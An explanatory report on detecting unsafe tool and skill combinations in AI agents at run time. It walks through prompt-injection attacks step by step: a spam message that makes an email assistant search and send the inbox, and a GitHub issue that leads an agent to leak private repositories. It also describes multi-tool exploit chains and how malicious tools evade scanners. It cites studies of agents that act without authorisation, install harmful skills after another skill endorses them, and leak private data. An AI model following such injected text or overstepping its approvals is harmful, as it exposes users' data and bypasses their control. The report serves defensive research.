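# Detecting unsafe combinations of tools, plugins and permissions in AI agents at run time

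## Why tools that are safe one by one can be unsafe together

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, which are functions that let it read a file, query a database, search the web or send a message. Organisations mostly decide what an agent may do one tool at a time, but an agent can use several permitted tools in a row to produce a result that nobody would have permitted. For example, it could read confidential records with one tool and email them outside the company with another. An unsafe combination is a set or sequence of individually permitted capabilities that breaks a policy when the agent uses them together. A runtime monitor is software that looks for such combinations while the agent works. It runs outside the model, receives each tool activation or call before it takes effect, and can stop or change it.

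Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces it through work on architectural mismatch from 1995 and on feature interaction from 2003, both concerned with components that pass their own checks but misbehave when combined. In those older systems, an engineer chose which components to combine and could test the result. With an agent, the model chooses during the run. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChainCaps* that this choice depends on the wording of the prompt, retrieved documents and earlier tool outputs, so often nobody knows the unsafe sequence until it happens.

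### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Other agents follow much the same one. The harness, which is the program around the model, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tool definitions into one prompt. The model then outputs either a final reply or a request for a tool call. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, and this repeats until the model outputs a final reply. A simple question may take two or three passes, but an agent could make hundreds of calls before it returns control to the user.

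To open a mailbox, the model produces text that requests a tool call, and the harness or a server executes the call. A monitor can intervene between the request and its execution.

Tool outputs go into the model's context, which is the text it can see. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the context also accumulates instructions, tool definitions, the conversation and the inputs to tool calls. A session is one continuous run with a single context. A developer can resume an Anthropic session later with everything the agent had read still in its context. When the context nears its limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Something the agent reads can therefore still influence a tool call hours later.

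The tools in the loop come from several sources. Codex has its own shell tool, a web search that OpenAI's programming interface provides, and whatever the user adds through plugins. A plugin is an installable package that adds tools, typically through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the part of the standard that covers them, specifies that a tool definition has a name, a description, a schema for its arguments and some optional fields. The model can find and call tools by itself, based on these definitions and the user's request. The standard recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it lets each application decide how to provide this. Protection can also differ between tools. The Codex sandbox covers only the harness's own shell tool, so tools from MCP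 servers need their own guardrails.

A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts. In the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed and released as an open standard, a skill is a folder with a text file that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. A skill can change what an agent does with its existing permissions, even if it adds no tools. The experiments in *CoSA* (2026) showed this by adding skills while keeping tools and permissions fixed. An agent might mistake one skill's assessment of a request for the approval that a later step requires.

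A permission is a right to use some data or system, or to take some action. In Anthropic's software, a developer can list which tools run without asking for approval and which are blocked, and can limit an approval to, for example, shell commands that begin with "npm". Each of these rules applies to one tool at a time. An agent's active set is all the tools and permissions it can use at a given moment, and none of these rules checks whether that set is safe as a whole.

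### Email-Bot

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a hypothetical assistant, Email-Bot, that helps a person manage an inbox. It reads and summarises new mail from all sorts of senders, reads the existing inbox for reminders and context, and sends replies and follow-ups on the owner's behalf. Each of these permissions seems reasonable. Email-Bot cannot summarise new mail without opening it, and it needs the old mail to know what a reply is about.

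Now a spam message arrives whose text includes an instruction to collect the private mail in the inbox and send it to the attacker. Run through the loop, the theft might go like this:

1. The owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The harness runs the reading tool and appends the spam to the context along with everything else.
2. The model takes the instruction in the spam for part of its task and requests a search of the inbox. The harness runs the search, and the results join the context.
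3. The model requests the sending tool, with the attacker's address as recipient and the search results as the body. The harness sends the message.

Each call used a tool that the owner had approved, and used it for the sort of thing it is there to do.

This is prompt injection, in which the model mistakes text in material the agent reads for an instruction. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term, explains that this happens because the owner's request and the stranger's email end up in one sequence of tokens, and models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. The attack does not work every time, since the same model may respond differently to the same text, but an attacker can try any number of wordings.

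Attackers do send such mail. In October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails contained hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. Attackers often hide such instructions in HTML comments or invisible text. In this campaign, the instructions could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent, so that the recipient would open it and click. This is less harmful than stealing an inbox, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, but the Email-Bot attack needs the same route into the model's context.

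### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison gave the combination its name in June 2025. The lethal trifecta is an agent's possession of all of the following:

- "access to your private data";
- "exposure to untrusted content", by which he means any mechanism that lets text or images under an attacker's control reach the model;
- an "ability to externally communicate" through some channel that would let a thief carry the data off.

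An attacker can then easily trick the agent into fetching the private data and handing it over. The last item includes any tool that makes a web request, even one that only loads an image, because the request can pass stolen text to whoever runs the site. An outbound tool is one that can carry data out of the organisation or account, even if its name doesn't include "send". A monitor therefore has to judge tools by their capability, meaning what they let the agent do.

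A single plugin can also provide the whole trifecta. Willison describes an attack on GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues filed by anyone, access private repositories, and open pull requests that exposed the private data. He also lists more than a dozen products with this kind of weakness since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. MCP encourages people to combine plugins themselves, and those who do have no vendor to block that channel for them.

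Meta published its Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025, with credit to Willison and to a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, agents "must satisfy no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- A: the agent "can process untrustworthy inputs", such as mail from strangers;
- B: it has "access to sensitive systems or private data";
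- C: it is able to "change state or communicate externally".

If a task needs all of A, B and C and the agent cannot start a new session with a fresh context, Meta would not let it operate autonomously. Meta would require, at a minimum, human approval of its actions or another reliable means of validation. Starting a new session helps because the empty context no longer contains the spam. A resumed session would still contain it, so it should not count as fresh.

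Email-Bot as first described has A, B and C together, and Meta shows how the attack fails when any one of them goes. Take away A, and the bot handles mail only from trusted senders such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. Without B, perhaps because the bot runs in a test environment, the injected instruction may succeed but finds nothing worth stealing. Restricting C means that the bot writes only to trusted recipients, or that a person checks each draft. Every version gives up something that made the assistant attractive, and Meta is open about the trade. (It also lets an agent move from one pair of properties to another in mid-session, under conditions.)

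The Rule of Two covers more than the trifecta. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) concedes that his trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes "change state" in property C as a fix. If Email-Bot could delete messages but not send anything, it would not have the full trifecta, but a line of text in a spam message could still make it empty the inbox. Property B is also broader because it includes sensitive systems as well as private data.

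Both formulas are based on what the agent could do, not on recognising an injection when one arrives. There was good reason for that in late 2025. Willison reports on an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules) with methods that adapted to each defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Human attackers in an online competition beat all 12. Meta calls the rule a supplement to ordinary security practice. A design can satisfy it and still fail, for example when the owner clicks through a warning without reading it.

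### When a check can run

When somebody installs a plugin or a skill, a reviewer can read its description and perhaps its code, but does not know which other tools it will be used with. The package that gives Email-Bot its sending tool may be harmless in many other agents. Its description may also be misleading. MCP requires the harness to distrust a tool's annotations (optional fields about its behaviour) unless they come from a trusted server.

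A tool becomes active when the model is able to call it. This can come much later, because harnesses increasingly delay activation until a task requires the tool. By default, Anthropic's software loads the definitions of MCP tools only on demand. An agent that uses Agent Skills starts with only the name and description of each skill and opens the full instructions when a task seems to match. An MCP server can also change its list of tools mid-conversation. Activation is the natural time to compare a new tool with those already active. If Email-Bot can already read strangers' mail and search the inbox, a monitor can flag the sending tool before any message is written. The monitor cannot determine whether harm would follow, and many sessions with all three capabilities will be harmless.

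When the agent calls a tool, the monitor has the actual arguments, such as the recipient and text of a message. Anthropic's harness supports hooks, which are functions that run before a tool does and can reject the call. If a hook rejects the call, the model receives the rejection instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue.

Checking each call separately can miss an attack made up of permitted calls. Email-Bot is only useful if the check allows it to open new mail, search the inbox and write to people. If the check allows each of these regardless of what came before, it also allows them in the order the attack uses. Inspecting the arguments helps somewhat. The check could refuse a message that copies old mail word for word, but the model can summarise or reword the mail. Jiang and colleagues call it permission laundering when restricted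 data passes through permitted steps that transform it or mix it with other data, and ends up somewhere it should never have reached. The attacker's address also looks like any other new address. Whether it is legitimate depends on whether the owner or the spam supplied it, which the check can only learn from an earlier step.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) gives an example from ordinary office software. Its policy allows an agent to query a database and to update a GitHub project, but denies a query followed by an update, because database records would flow to an outside service. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) treats authorising a call and authorising a chain of calls as separate tasks, and limits the chain to what every tool's policy allows.

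The servers behind the tools cannot easily detect unsafe combinations of calls. The July 2026 version of Model Context Protocol (2026) removed protocol-level sessions, so each request is self-contained and any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to link calls must issue an explicit identifier, which the model includes in later calls. A mail server that receives a request to send a message normally has no record that the same agent searched a payroll database on another server a minute earlier. A monitor therefore has to keep its own record of the session, either in the harness or in a proxy that all calls pass through.

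### Conflicts without an attacker

Jiang and colleagues open with the example of an agent asked for an executive summary. It reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. All four calls are authorised and there is no prompt injection, yet salary data meant for internal use ends up in an outbound message. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness with built-in policy checks, similarly treats the language model as an unreliable decision-maker that may misunderstand a policy or generalise too far, without assuming malice.

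*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, update an event and send an email. Its job is to resolve clashes and tell the people affected. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its note to colleagues.

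This leak needs only properties B and C of Meta's Rule of Two. The text that caused it came from the user, so an agent that accepted only trusted input, and therefore satisfied the rule, could make the same mistake. Meta lists agent mistakes among the things the rule doesn't cover. Doshi and colleagues mention a blunt remedy, forbidding any email after the agent has listed the calendar's events. That would stop the leak but also most of the agent's useful work, because the agent has to read the calendar to find a clash and then write to the people in the meeting. The harmless and harmful notifications use the same tools in the same order, and differ only in which facts from the calendar they include.

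## How combinations go wrong, and how often

The Email-Bot theft and the calendar leak both end with private data in an outgoing message. Tools can also combine to run a stranger's code or change a record without approval, neither of which requires data to leave the organisation. These failures differ in whether one step passes data, an instruction, an opinion or an approval to the next. Most research measuring them dates from 2026 and uses simulated services, so its percentages describe agents in tests better than agents in daily use.

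### Sensitive data reaching an outbound tool

This failure needs only two tools, one that reads the data and one that sends it. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* describes a related failure in which the data stays inside the organisation. A database tool passes confidential records to a planning tool that is not cleared to process them and whose access controls only meet the standard for less sensitive material.

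The GitHub leak that Willison lists among his examples of the lethal trifecta belongs here. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) first reported it on 26 May 2025. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. The attack needs a user who has both kinds of repository and has connected an agent to GitHub through the company's official MCP server. It goes like this:

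1. The attacker files an issue on the public repository, with instructions for an agent in its text.
2. The user asks the agent to look at the open issues, and the agent reads the attacker's text.
3. The agent follows the instructions and fetches data from the user's private repositories.
4. It puts the data in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. Because the project is public, the attacker can read it.

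Invariant's researchers tried this with Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop application, on repositories they had set up for the purpose. The public project was a small Pac-Man game. Willison's post, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes the malicious issue's friendly opening, which praises the project and laments that its author is not better known. To remedy this, the issue requests a new chapter and instructs the agent to read the README files (introductions) of all the author's repositories. The agent's pull request revealed the names of private repositories and the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

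This was a demonstration by Invariant Labs, which had a security scanner to promote, and its report describes no real victim. It is still useful because every tool involved was trustworthy and worked as intended. Invariant found no flaw in the server's code and concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem with a server patch. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. Invariant proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session. A monitor can enforce this by comparing the repository named in each call with those named in earlier calls, but the rule would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories.

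Two months later, Invariant Labs (2025) argued that securing an agent means considering every possible combination of its tools. Twenty tools can form more than a million combinations, not counting the orders in which an agent could call them.

### Untrusted text steering a powerful tool

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a promising result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step makes sense for the task, but if an attacker wrote the download, the agent has run the attacker's program on the user's computer. The attack works even if the agent has no access to private data.

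This example comes from *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), which searched for such chains in 20 popular open-source agent applications, including AutoGPT and LangChain. It used fuzzing, which means giving software many altered inputs and watching for failures. Among the applications' 998 tools, it first found 199 in which an input could reach a risky operation, such as running a shell command or querying a database. It then worked backwards to the tools that could supply that input, either directly or through a saved file or database record. This produced 2,388 candidate chains.

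An agent won't necessarily follow a chain that exists, so a language model wrote a prompt for each chain and revised it until the agent completed the chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains. The program then inserted harmful inputs, altered them when the model refused, and checked whether they took effect at the risky operation.

The tests confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of these vulnerabilities (83%) needed more than one tool. The program found only 63 when its search for chains was switched off. A test that examines tools one at a time could therefore miss most of the vulnerabilities an attacker could use.

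The 83% is not a base rate, because the researchers built their program to look for chains. The study also shows what agents can be made to do rather than what they tend to do. In a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the intended chain in only 27% of runs before the model revised the prompts, and in 95% afterwards. The harmful input came from the user in 225 of the 365 cases, which is serious for a company that offers an agent to the public. Somebody running an agent on their own mail has more reason to worry about the other 140, in which the input came from outside material such as web pages.

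*STAC* (2025) tested attacks that chain tool calls, where every call but the last is harmless by itself, and reports an average success rate of 91.2%.

### An assessment taken for an authorisation

*CoSA* includes a worked case of a recruiting agent with three skills. One assesses how well a candidate fits a role, another recommends a next step, and the third can update the company's applicant records. The user asked the agent to use all three on a finalist and update her record to match the result. The agent obtained a recommendation for a final interview and moved her record to that stage. The simulated recruiting system logged the change as having no valid authorisation.

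Although the user had arguably asked for the update, it counted as a violation because the task's policy required separate authorisation, which a recommendation does not provide. The recommending skill had only given advice, and the updating skill had no part in producing it. The agent connected the two by treating the advice as a decision.

Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, measured how much a favourable review from one skill affects whether an agent installs another. They gave agents based on five models the chance to install a harmful skill, with 401 trials per model. Without a review, the agents installed it in 1.10% of trials on average. When a security-review skill had endorsed it first, they installed it in 83.89%. After an endorsement, Claude Opus 4.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 installed it every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in about a quarter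 of trials. A person who trusted the mistaken review might also have installed the skill, but a policy that requires approval before installation gives little protection if the agent accepts another skill's endorsement in place of that approval.

Milder influence also increased approvals. In another test, Xie and colleagues presented agents with 118 risky decisions in areas such as finance, privacy and human resources. The agents approved 15.7% of requests when the surrounding text was unrelated to the decision, 27.0% when it was an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0% when an advisory skill added a favourable assessment that explicitly fell short of approval. The task description alone therefore accounted for more than half of the increase. Results varied widely across the ten models. Kimi-K2's approval rate rose from 47.3% to 88.4%, while GPT-5.4's fell slightly, from 9.5% to 7.3%.

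### An approval applied to the wrong target

An approval normally covers a particular action on a particular thing. If a manager approves sending a candidate's file to one recruitment agency, an agent that finds the word "approved" in its context might send the file to another agency. A monitor that records only whether somebody has approved a disclosure would allow this.

*CoSA* documents a related case, in which an agent prepared scheduling material about a candidate to share in an external workspace. One skill found the relevant material, and the agent wrote a document that included the candidate's current stage and recommended follow-up. A second skill then posted the document to the workspace, although nobody had authorised that recipient. The user's request had warned the agent that relevance to the task was not sufficient evidence that the recipient was authorised.

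Targets can also pass from one skill to another without approval. Xie and colleagues paired skills that could only look things up with skills that could act, for instance by changing access permissions or controlling a device. They counted a trial as harmful only if the agent acted on the item the lookup skill had found. This happened in an average of 1.4% of trials across nine models with the acting skill alone, and in 33.6% with both skills and a neutrally worded request. The 1.4% figure is partly a result of the study's design, since an agent without the lookup skill will often have no target to act on.

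The rate of harm again varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4 caused harm in 91.5% of these trials and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. GPT-5.5 caused harm in 48.1%, compared with 4.4% for its predecessor GPT-5.4, so a newer model is not always safer. All the trials ran in simulated environments, and real systems may have other controls that would stop some of the actions.

### Contradictory changes to the same thing

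Two tools can also work against each other. For example, an agent that keeps customer records up to date might read an email from a customer who has moved and use one tool to enter the new address. Later it might run a second tool that synchronises records with the billing system and restores the old address. Both tools report success, and the next parcel goes to the wrong house. This failure involves no attacker or secret data, and it resembles the feature interactions that engineers studied before agents existed.

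There is little evidence on how often agents cause clashes between legitimate changes. Wu and colleagues point out that tools often have lasting side effects, such as overwriting a file or updating a record, but they tested for harmful inputs, not for these clashes. *CoSA* counts changes that nobody authorised, but in the address example the agent may have had authority to make both changes.

### The CoSA experiment

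*CoSA*, from October 2026, tests what happens when somebody adds a few harmless-looking skills to an agent that already has dozens. It begins with a smaller study of 60 tasks, using skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Every skill had passed a static security check, which inspects a skill's instructions, scripts and other files without running it. The requests named the skills to use. Agents broke the task's policy in 41 of the 60 tasks when they had all the named skills, and in 5 when they had only one. They completed 55 tasks in each condition, so checking only task completion would not have revealed the difference.

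The researchers identified four mechanisms behind the violations:

- "Security-context attenuation" means that a restriction gets lost along the way. A skill summarises internal notes, for example, and the summary no longer carries the information that the notes were internal.
- "Semantic interface bridging" happens when one skill converts material into a form that another skill accepts. Notes that were too disorganised for a submission tool become a neat file that it can send.
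- "Semantic authority promotion" is the mistake in the recruiting case, where an agent treats a score or recommendation as permission.
- "Target/action binding drift" means that evidence or approval loses its connection to the action, object or recipient it was meant for.

Several mechanisms can occur together. In one case, an agent prepared a package about a candidate for an outside partner. A reporting skill organised the interview evidence but left in internal review conclusions and an exception to the salary band. It also put everything into a format that the partner's system accepted. The material lost its restriction and became easy to send in the same step, and the agent then sent the package.

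For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 288 business tasks, 72 each in recruiting, finance, IT and general business. A third of the tasks tested for data leaks, a third for unauthorised changes to records and a third for running code without authorisation. The requests did not mention skills, and the agents chose which ones to use from a pool of 49 to 73, depending on the domain. All these skills had passed the static check.

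The researchers then added two new skills to the recruiting pool and three to each other pool, never more than 5% of the pool's original number of skills. Some added a business operation that the pool lacked, and others changed how existing skills exchanged material or used each other's decisions. Each new skill had a plausible business purpose and passed the same check. The researchers did not change the existing skills, the tools or the permissions.

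Five models ran every task in three harnesses (OpenClaw, OpenHands and OpenCode), for 4,320 runs with the original skills and 4,320 with the additions. The share of runs that violated policy rose from 35.02% to 58.45% with the additions. It rose for every model in every harness, by 8 to 35 percentage points. GPT-5.6 was the most resistant model, but it broke policy in roughly a third of its runs after the additions.

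Agents might make more mistakes simply because they have more skills to choose from. The researchers tested this in OpenClaw by adding the same number of skills in different ways.

| Skills available in OpenClaw | Runs that broke policy |
|---|---|
| Original pool | 31.94% |
| Original pool plus random benign skills from the same domain | 26.39% |
| Original pool plus random picks from the researchers' candidates | 43.40% |
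| Original pool plus the candidates that the researchers' method selected | 54.24% |

Adding random benign skills lowered the rate, so a larger pool does not explain the increase. The rate appears to depend much more on what the added skills do and how they fit with those already present. However, the researchers drew only one random sample for each of the two random conditions, so the apparent benefit of adding benign skills could be due to chance.

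They also ran Cisco's Skill Scanner on the pools, using its analysis of how skills might interact. It gave one high-severity warning about data relay for each original pool and no critical ones. Those counts stayed the same after the additions, and the only change was two low-severity findings in finance. An operator watching for new severe alerts would have seen no sign that violations had risen by 23 percentage points. However, the scanner had already warned about each pool, and a cautious operator might have acted on that. Logs of which skills an agent opened would not have helped much either. Across 180 groups of runs, the share of runs in which agents opened an added skill had almost no correlation (0.058) with the size of the increase in violations.

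These figures are limited because each task ran only once per condition for each model and harness, and because a language model judged whether the agent had broken the policy, although it could count only concrete effects such as data reaching a forbidden destination. In 1,162 pairs of runs, the agent complied with the original skills and broke policy with the additions, while 150 pairs went the other way. The researchers asked GPT-5 to trace each of the 1,162 new violations, and all of them met the criterion for involving an added skill. However, the 150 reversals suggest that chance also changed some outcomes, so the added skills may not explain every new violation.

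The researchers built every task around a particular risk and chose the additions to create conflicts, so the 35% and 58% figures don't estimate how often agents break policy in an ordinary office. None of these runs used CoSA-Guard, the check on pending actions that the paper also introduces. The experiment is best read as evidence that a few additions can greatly increase violations even when every skill passes inspection.

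### Risky pairs among published skills

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) estimated how often risky pairs occur in a real registry. They collected 1,520 skills from ClawHub and searched their code and descriptions for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files, accessing credentials and sending data over a network. They also listed ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files together with sending data over a network. On their own, 651 of the skills contained none of these combinations. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and 22.25% of the pairs contained a forbidden combination once the two skills' capabilities were combined.

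That method produces many false alarms. A skill can mention a network without using one, and two skills may have no plausible reason to exchange data. A human reviewer therefore examined 200 of the matches between a pair and a forbidden combination, with help from two language models. After weighting for how common each combination was, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). For the most common combination, file reading with network access, only 2 of the 20 matches examined were real risks.

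Wang and colleagues convert this to about 4% of all pairs, assuming that a pair's different matches tend to be valid or invalid together. At that rate, 20 of these skills picked at random would form 190 pairs, seven or eight of them risky. A monitor that used the same rules would find those pairs, but roughly four out of five of its alerts would be false.

A risky pair of skills also does not make a model more willing to cause harm. In one control, the researchers directly asked six models to download and run a program, and varied only which skills the models could see. The models agreed in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, in 12 with an unrelated pair and in 11 with a pair that had the capabilities for the job. The test recorded only the models' replies and gave them no tools to act with. It also asked for the dangerous action outright, whereas the CoSA experiment used ordinary business requests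 and found that the choice of skills did change how often agents broke policy.

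## What the monitor must know about each tool

A monitor compares records of what each tool can do, so its verdicts are only as accurate as those records. If a record lists a capability the tool lacks, the monitor raises false alarms, as in Wang and colleagues' study of ClawHub. It can also miss an unsafe combination when a record omits a capability. For example, if the record of Email-Bot's sending tool leaves out that it can write to outside addresses, the monitor will raise no alert when the tool is combined with the inbox search.

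### The facts to record

To recognise the combinations described so far, a monitor needs six facts about each tool. For Email-Bot, the record might look like this:

| Fact | Inbox search | Sending tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data it reads | All of the owner's mail | Only the text that the model passes to it |
| Data it sends | Nothing beyond the mail provider | A message to any address |
| State it changes | None | Sends mail that nobody can recall |
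| Code it runs | None supplied by the agent | None supplied by the agent |
| Trust in the source | Known developer, but results include strangers' text | Known developer, and returns only a delivery report |
| Scope of permission | The whole mailbox | Any recipient, in the owner's name |

The monitor needs to know how far to trust both a tool's developer and the people whose text the tool returns. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, GitHub's own server gave the agent an issue written by an attacker, so a single "trusted" label on that server would have hidden the risk.

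The scope of a tool's permissions depends on how it was installed. A GitHub tool with a key to one repository can leak much less than the same tool with a key to every repository. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a tool on the user's own computer inherits the agent's access to files, including stored passwords and the agent's memory. A weather tool has no use for those files but may be able to read them unless a sandbox prevents it.

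*ToolGuardian* stores such facts as short logical statements, for example that a tool has network access or changes GitHub issues, so that a rule can combine facts about several tools. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring every MCP server to label its tools' capabilities, the confidentiality of their data and the trustworthiness of their output. A label can also be "unsure", which could trigger a request for the user to confirm. They have tested the idea only in a formal model of the calendar agent, and they accept that labels from an open marketplace would need certification or some other reason to trust them.

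### What the developer declares

The easiest evidence to obtain is what the developer has written about the tool, such as its description, README file and interface specification. This is the first of ToolGuardian's four levels of evidence. It shows the tool's purpose and advertised capabilities, but omits anything the developer forgot to mention or chose to hide.

MCP also has a standard form for some of these declarations. Since March 2025, a tool definition has been able to include annotations that answer four yes-or-no questions about the tool:

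- The read-only hint indicates whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged. The default is no.
- The destructive hint indicates whether its changes might delete or overwrite something, as opposed to only adding to it. The default is yes.
- The idempotent hint indicates whether it is safe to repeat a call with the same arguments. The default is no.
- The open-world hint indicates whether the tool deals with outside parties, such as websites. The default is yes.

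Each default describes the riskiest case, so a hint from an untrusted server can only make its tool look safer than the default, and there is no reason to believe the hint. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a post on the project's blog, gives the example of a server that declares a tool read-only and then deletes the user's files. Hints are more useful when there is another reason to trust the server, for example because the same company runs the server and the monitor.

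Even accurate hints would leave gaps. None of the four indicates whether a tool reads private data, so Email-Bot's inbox search could be correctly labeled read-only with no indication that it reads private email. The open-world hint is also ambiguous, because "external" could mean outside the company's network or just outside the user's computer. Many servers supply no annotations, and the programs that connect to them vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

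Developers have proposed several additions to tool annotations, including a scheme from GitHub and OpenAI employees for labelling trust and sensitivity. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, set up a group to review the proposals, but the group can only make recommendations. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to annotations in the July revision of the standard, and its index of accepted and final proposals, with entries up to 5 October 2026, includes none of the proposed annotations. Meanwhile, a company that controls both the server and the monitor can put its own labels in a free-form metadata field, but other companies' software will ignore them.

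### What traces, trial runs and source code add

ToolGuardian's second level is a trace of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or connect to a network. The trace records what the tool did during a run, which may differ from its description. If a tool that converts PDF files to text opens a network connection, a reviewer has reason to investigate. But a weather tool normally connects to a network, so a reviewer cannot tell from the trace alone whether it is requesting the forecast or stealing data.

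At the third level, the reviewer runs the tool in a controlled environment with typical inputs and mock versions of the services it uses. This shows where the tool sends its requests, what kinds of data it reads, which commands it runs and what it changes. The reviewer can compare these effects with the description and record any mismatch, such as a network request the developer never declared. However, a trial run exercises only some of the code, so a tool that misbehaves only with a particular input or setting will pass if the trial doesn't include it.

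The fourth level is source analysis, in which a program examines the tool's code without running it. It can find branches that no trial reached, as well as dangerous functions and network addresses written into the code. But it tends to overstate what a tool does, because it may flag code that never runs.

Many vendors don't publish their tools' source code, so customers can't analyze it. If the tool also runs on someone else's server, the customer can't trace its system calls either, and has only the developer's declarations and whatever a trial run shows from outside.

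### ToolGuardian's test on 16 tools

The researchers tested how much each level of evidence helps a reviewer decide which tools to admit. They used eight harmless MCP tools and eight malicious ones, which they made by adding harmful behaviour to real open-source tools without changing the tools' descriptions. They applied a policy written as logical rules to all 16 tools four times, adding one level of evidence each time. The policy could reject a tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or admit it freely.

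The researchers summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of rejected tools that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious tools that the policy rejected). F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect policy scores 1. With the first three levels of evidence, the policy rejected six of the eight malicious tools and no harmless ones, so its precision was 1, its recall was 0.75 and its F1 score was 0.86.

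| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Also system-call traces | 5 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Also trial runs | 6 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Also source analysis | 7 | 2 | 0.82 |

With descriptions alone, the policy rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones, as expected, since the malicious tools had the descriptions of honest tools. Adding the traces raised the score because the policy then accepted the five harmless tools, while it rejected the same number of malicious tools as before.

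Source analysis helped the policy reject one more malicious tool, but it also led the policy to reject two harmless ones. One was a terminal controller, which lets an agent operate the computer's command line. The analysis correctly found that the tool could start other programs, run code and capture the screen. The policy rejected this combination as too dangerous, although an administrator might want the tool for exactly those capabilities.

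The drop from 0.86 to 0.82 is therefore a poor reason to leave source analysis out of a run-time monitor. The extra evidence described the terminal controller more completely, and the mistake was to reject the tool outright. A monitor can keep such a tool in use and apply the same facts when the agent combines it with others. ToolGuardian's own tests of run-time decisions used all four levels. Even at admission, the trade was worthwhile if missing a malicious tool does more harm than losing two useful ones.

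The policy never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, whatever the evidence. At the third level, where it scored best, it restricted all eight harmless tools and the two malicious ones it had failed to reject. F1 counts a restricted tool as admitted, so the score doesn't reflect the inconvenience to users. A second version of the policy, which added up risk points, rejected all eight malicious tools when given the full evidence, but it also rejected five of the harmless ones. With so few tools, one different decision would noticeably change any of these results.

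### How far hidden behaviour can be detected

Hu and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether scanners can find harmful code. They used language models to write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours, such as sending the user's files to an attacker, planting false records in the agent's memory or encrypting files. They also hid such code in 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces. They ran a sample of 130 altered tools, and all of them still did their advertised jobs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect them. Commercial models with their safety training intact also wrote malicious tools, at an average cost of one to four US cents each.

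The researchers then tried six scanners on these tools and on 1,147 repositories of harmless ones. VirusTotal, which pools the results of many antivirus programs, missed all 1,300 of the purpose-built malicious tools. Cisco's MCP Scanner caught 80% to 95% of the tools that sent data or files to a remote address, the behaviours that matter most for data theft. It flagged fewer than 1% of the harmless repositories, but it missed every tool that planted false records.

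Using all six scanners together and heeding any alert reduced the misses to about a quarter of the purpose-built tools and 8% of the altered ones, but the combination also flagged about two thirds of the harmless repositories. Hu and colleagues report an accuracy of 81% for this combination. A scanner that flagged everything would have scored 86%, because malicious samples outnumbered harmless repositories by about six to one.

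Some of the detections were probably accidental too. Semgrep, which searches code for suspicious patterns, missed almost 99% of the purpose-built tools but only 57% of the real tools with malicious code added. In the real tools, it may often have flagged the ordinary code around the malicious part.

These scanners inspect tools without running them. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that they therefore miss attacks that depend on the model's participation. An attacker can write a tool description that persuades the model to include the location of a sensitive file in its request, and write code that does harm when it receives that location. The description and the code each look less harmful alone than together. In tests with five models and the applications Cursor and Claude Desktop, two attacks split this way succeeded between 67%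 and 100% of the time.

Their detector, Connor, compares what a server does with what it claims to do:

1. It checks the command that starts the server for signs of an attack, such as a hidden connection to another computer.
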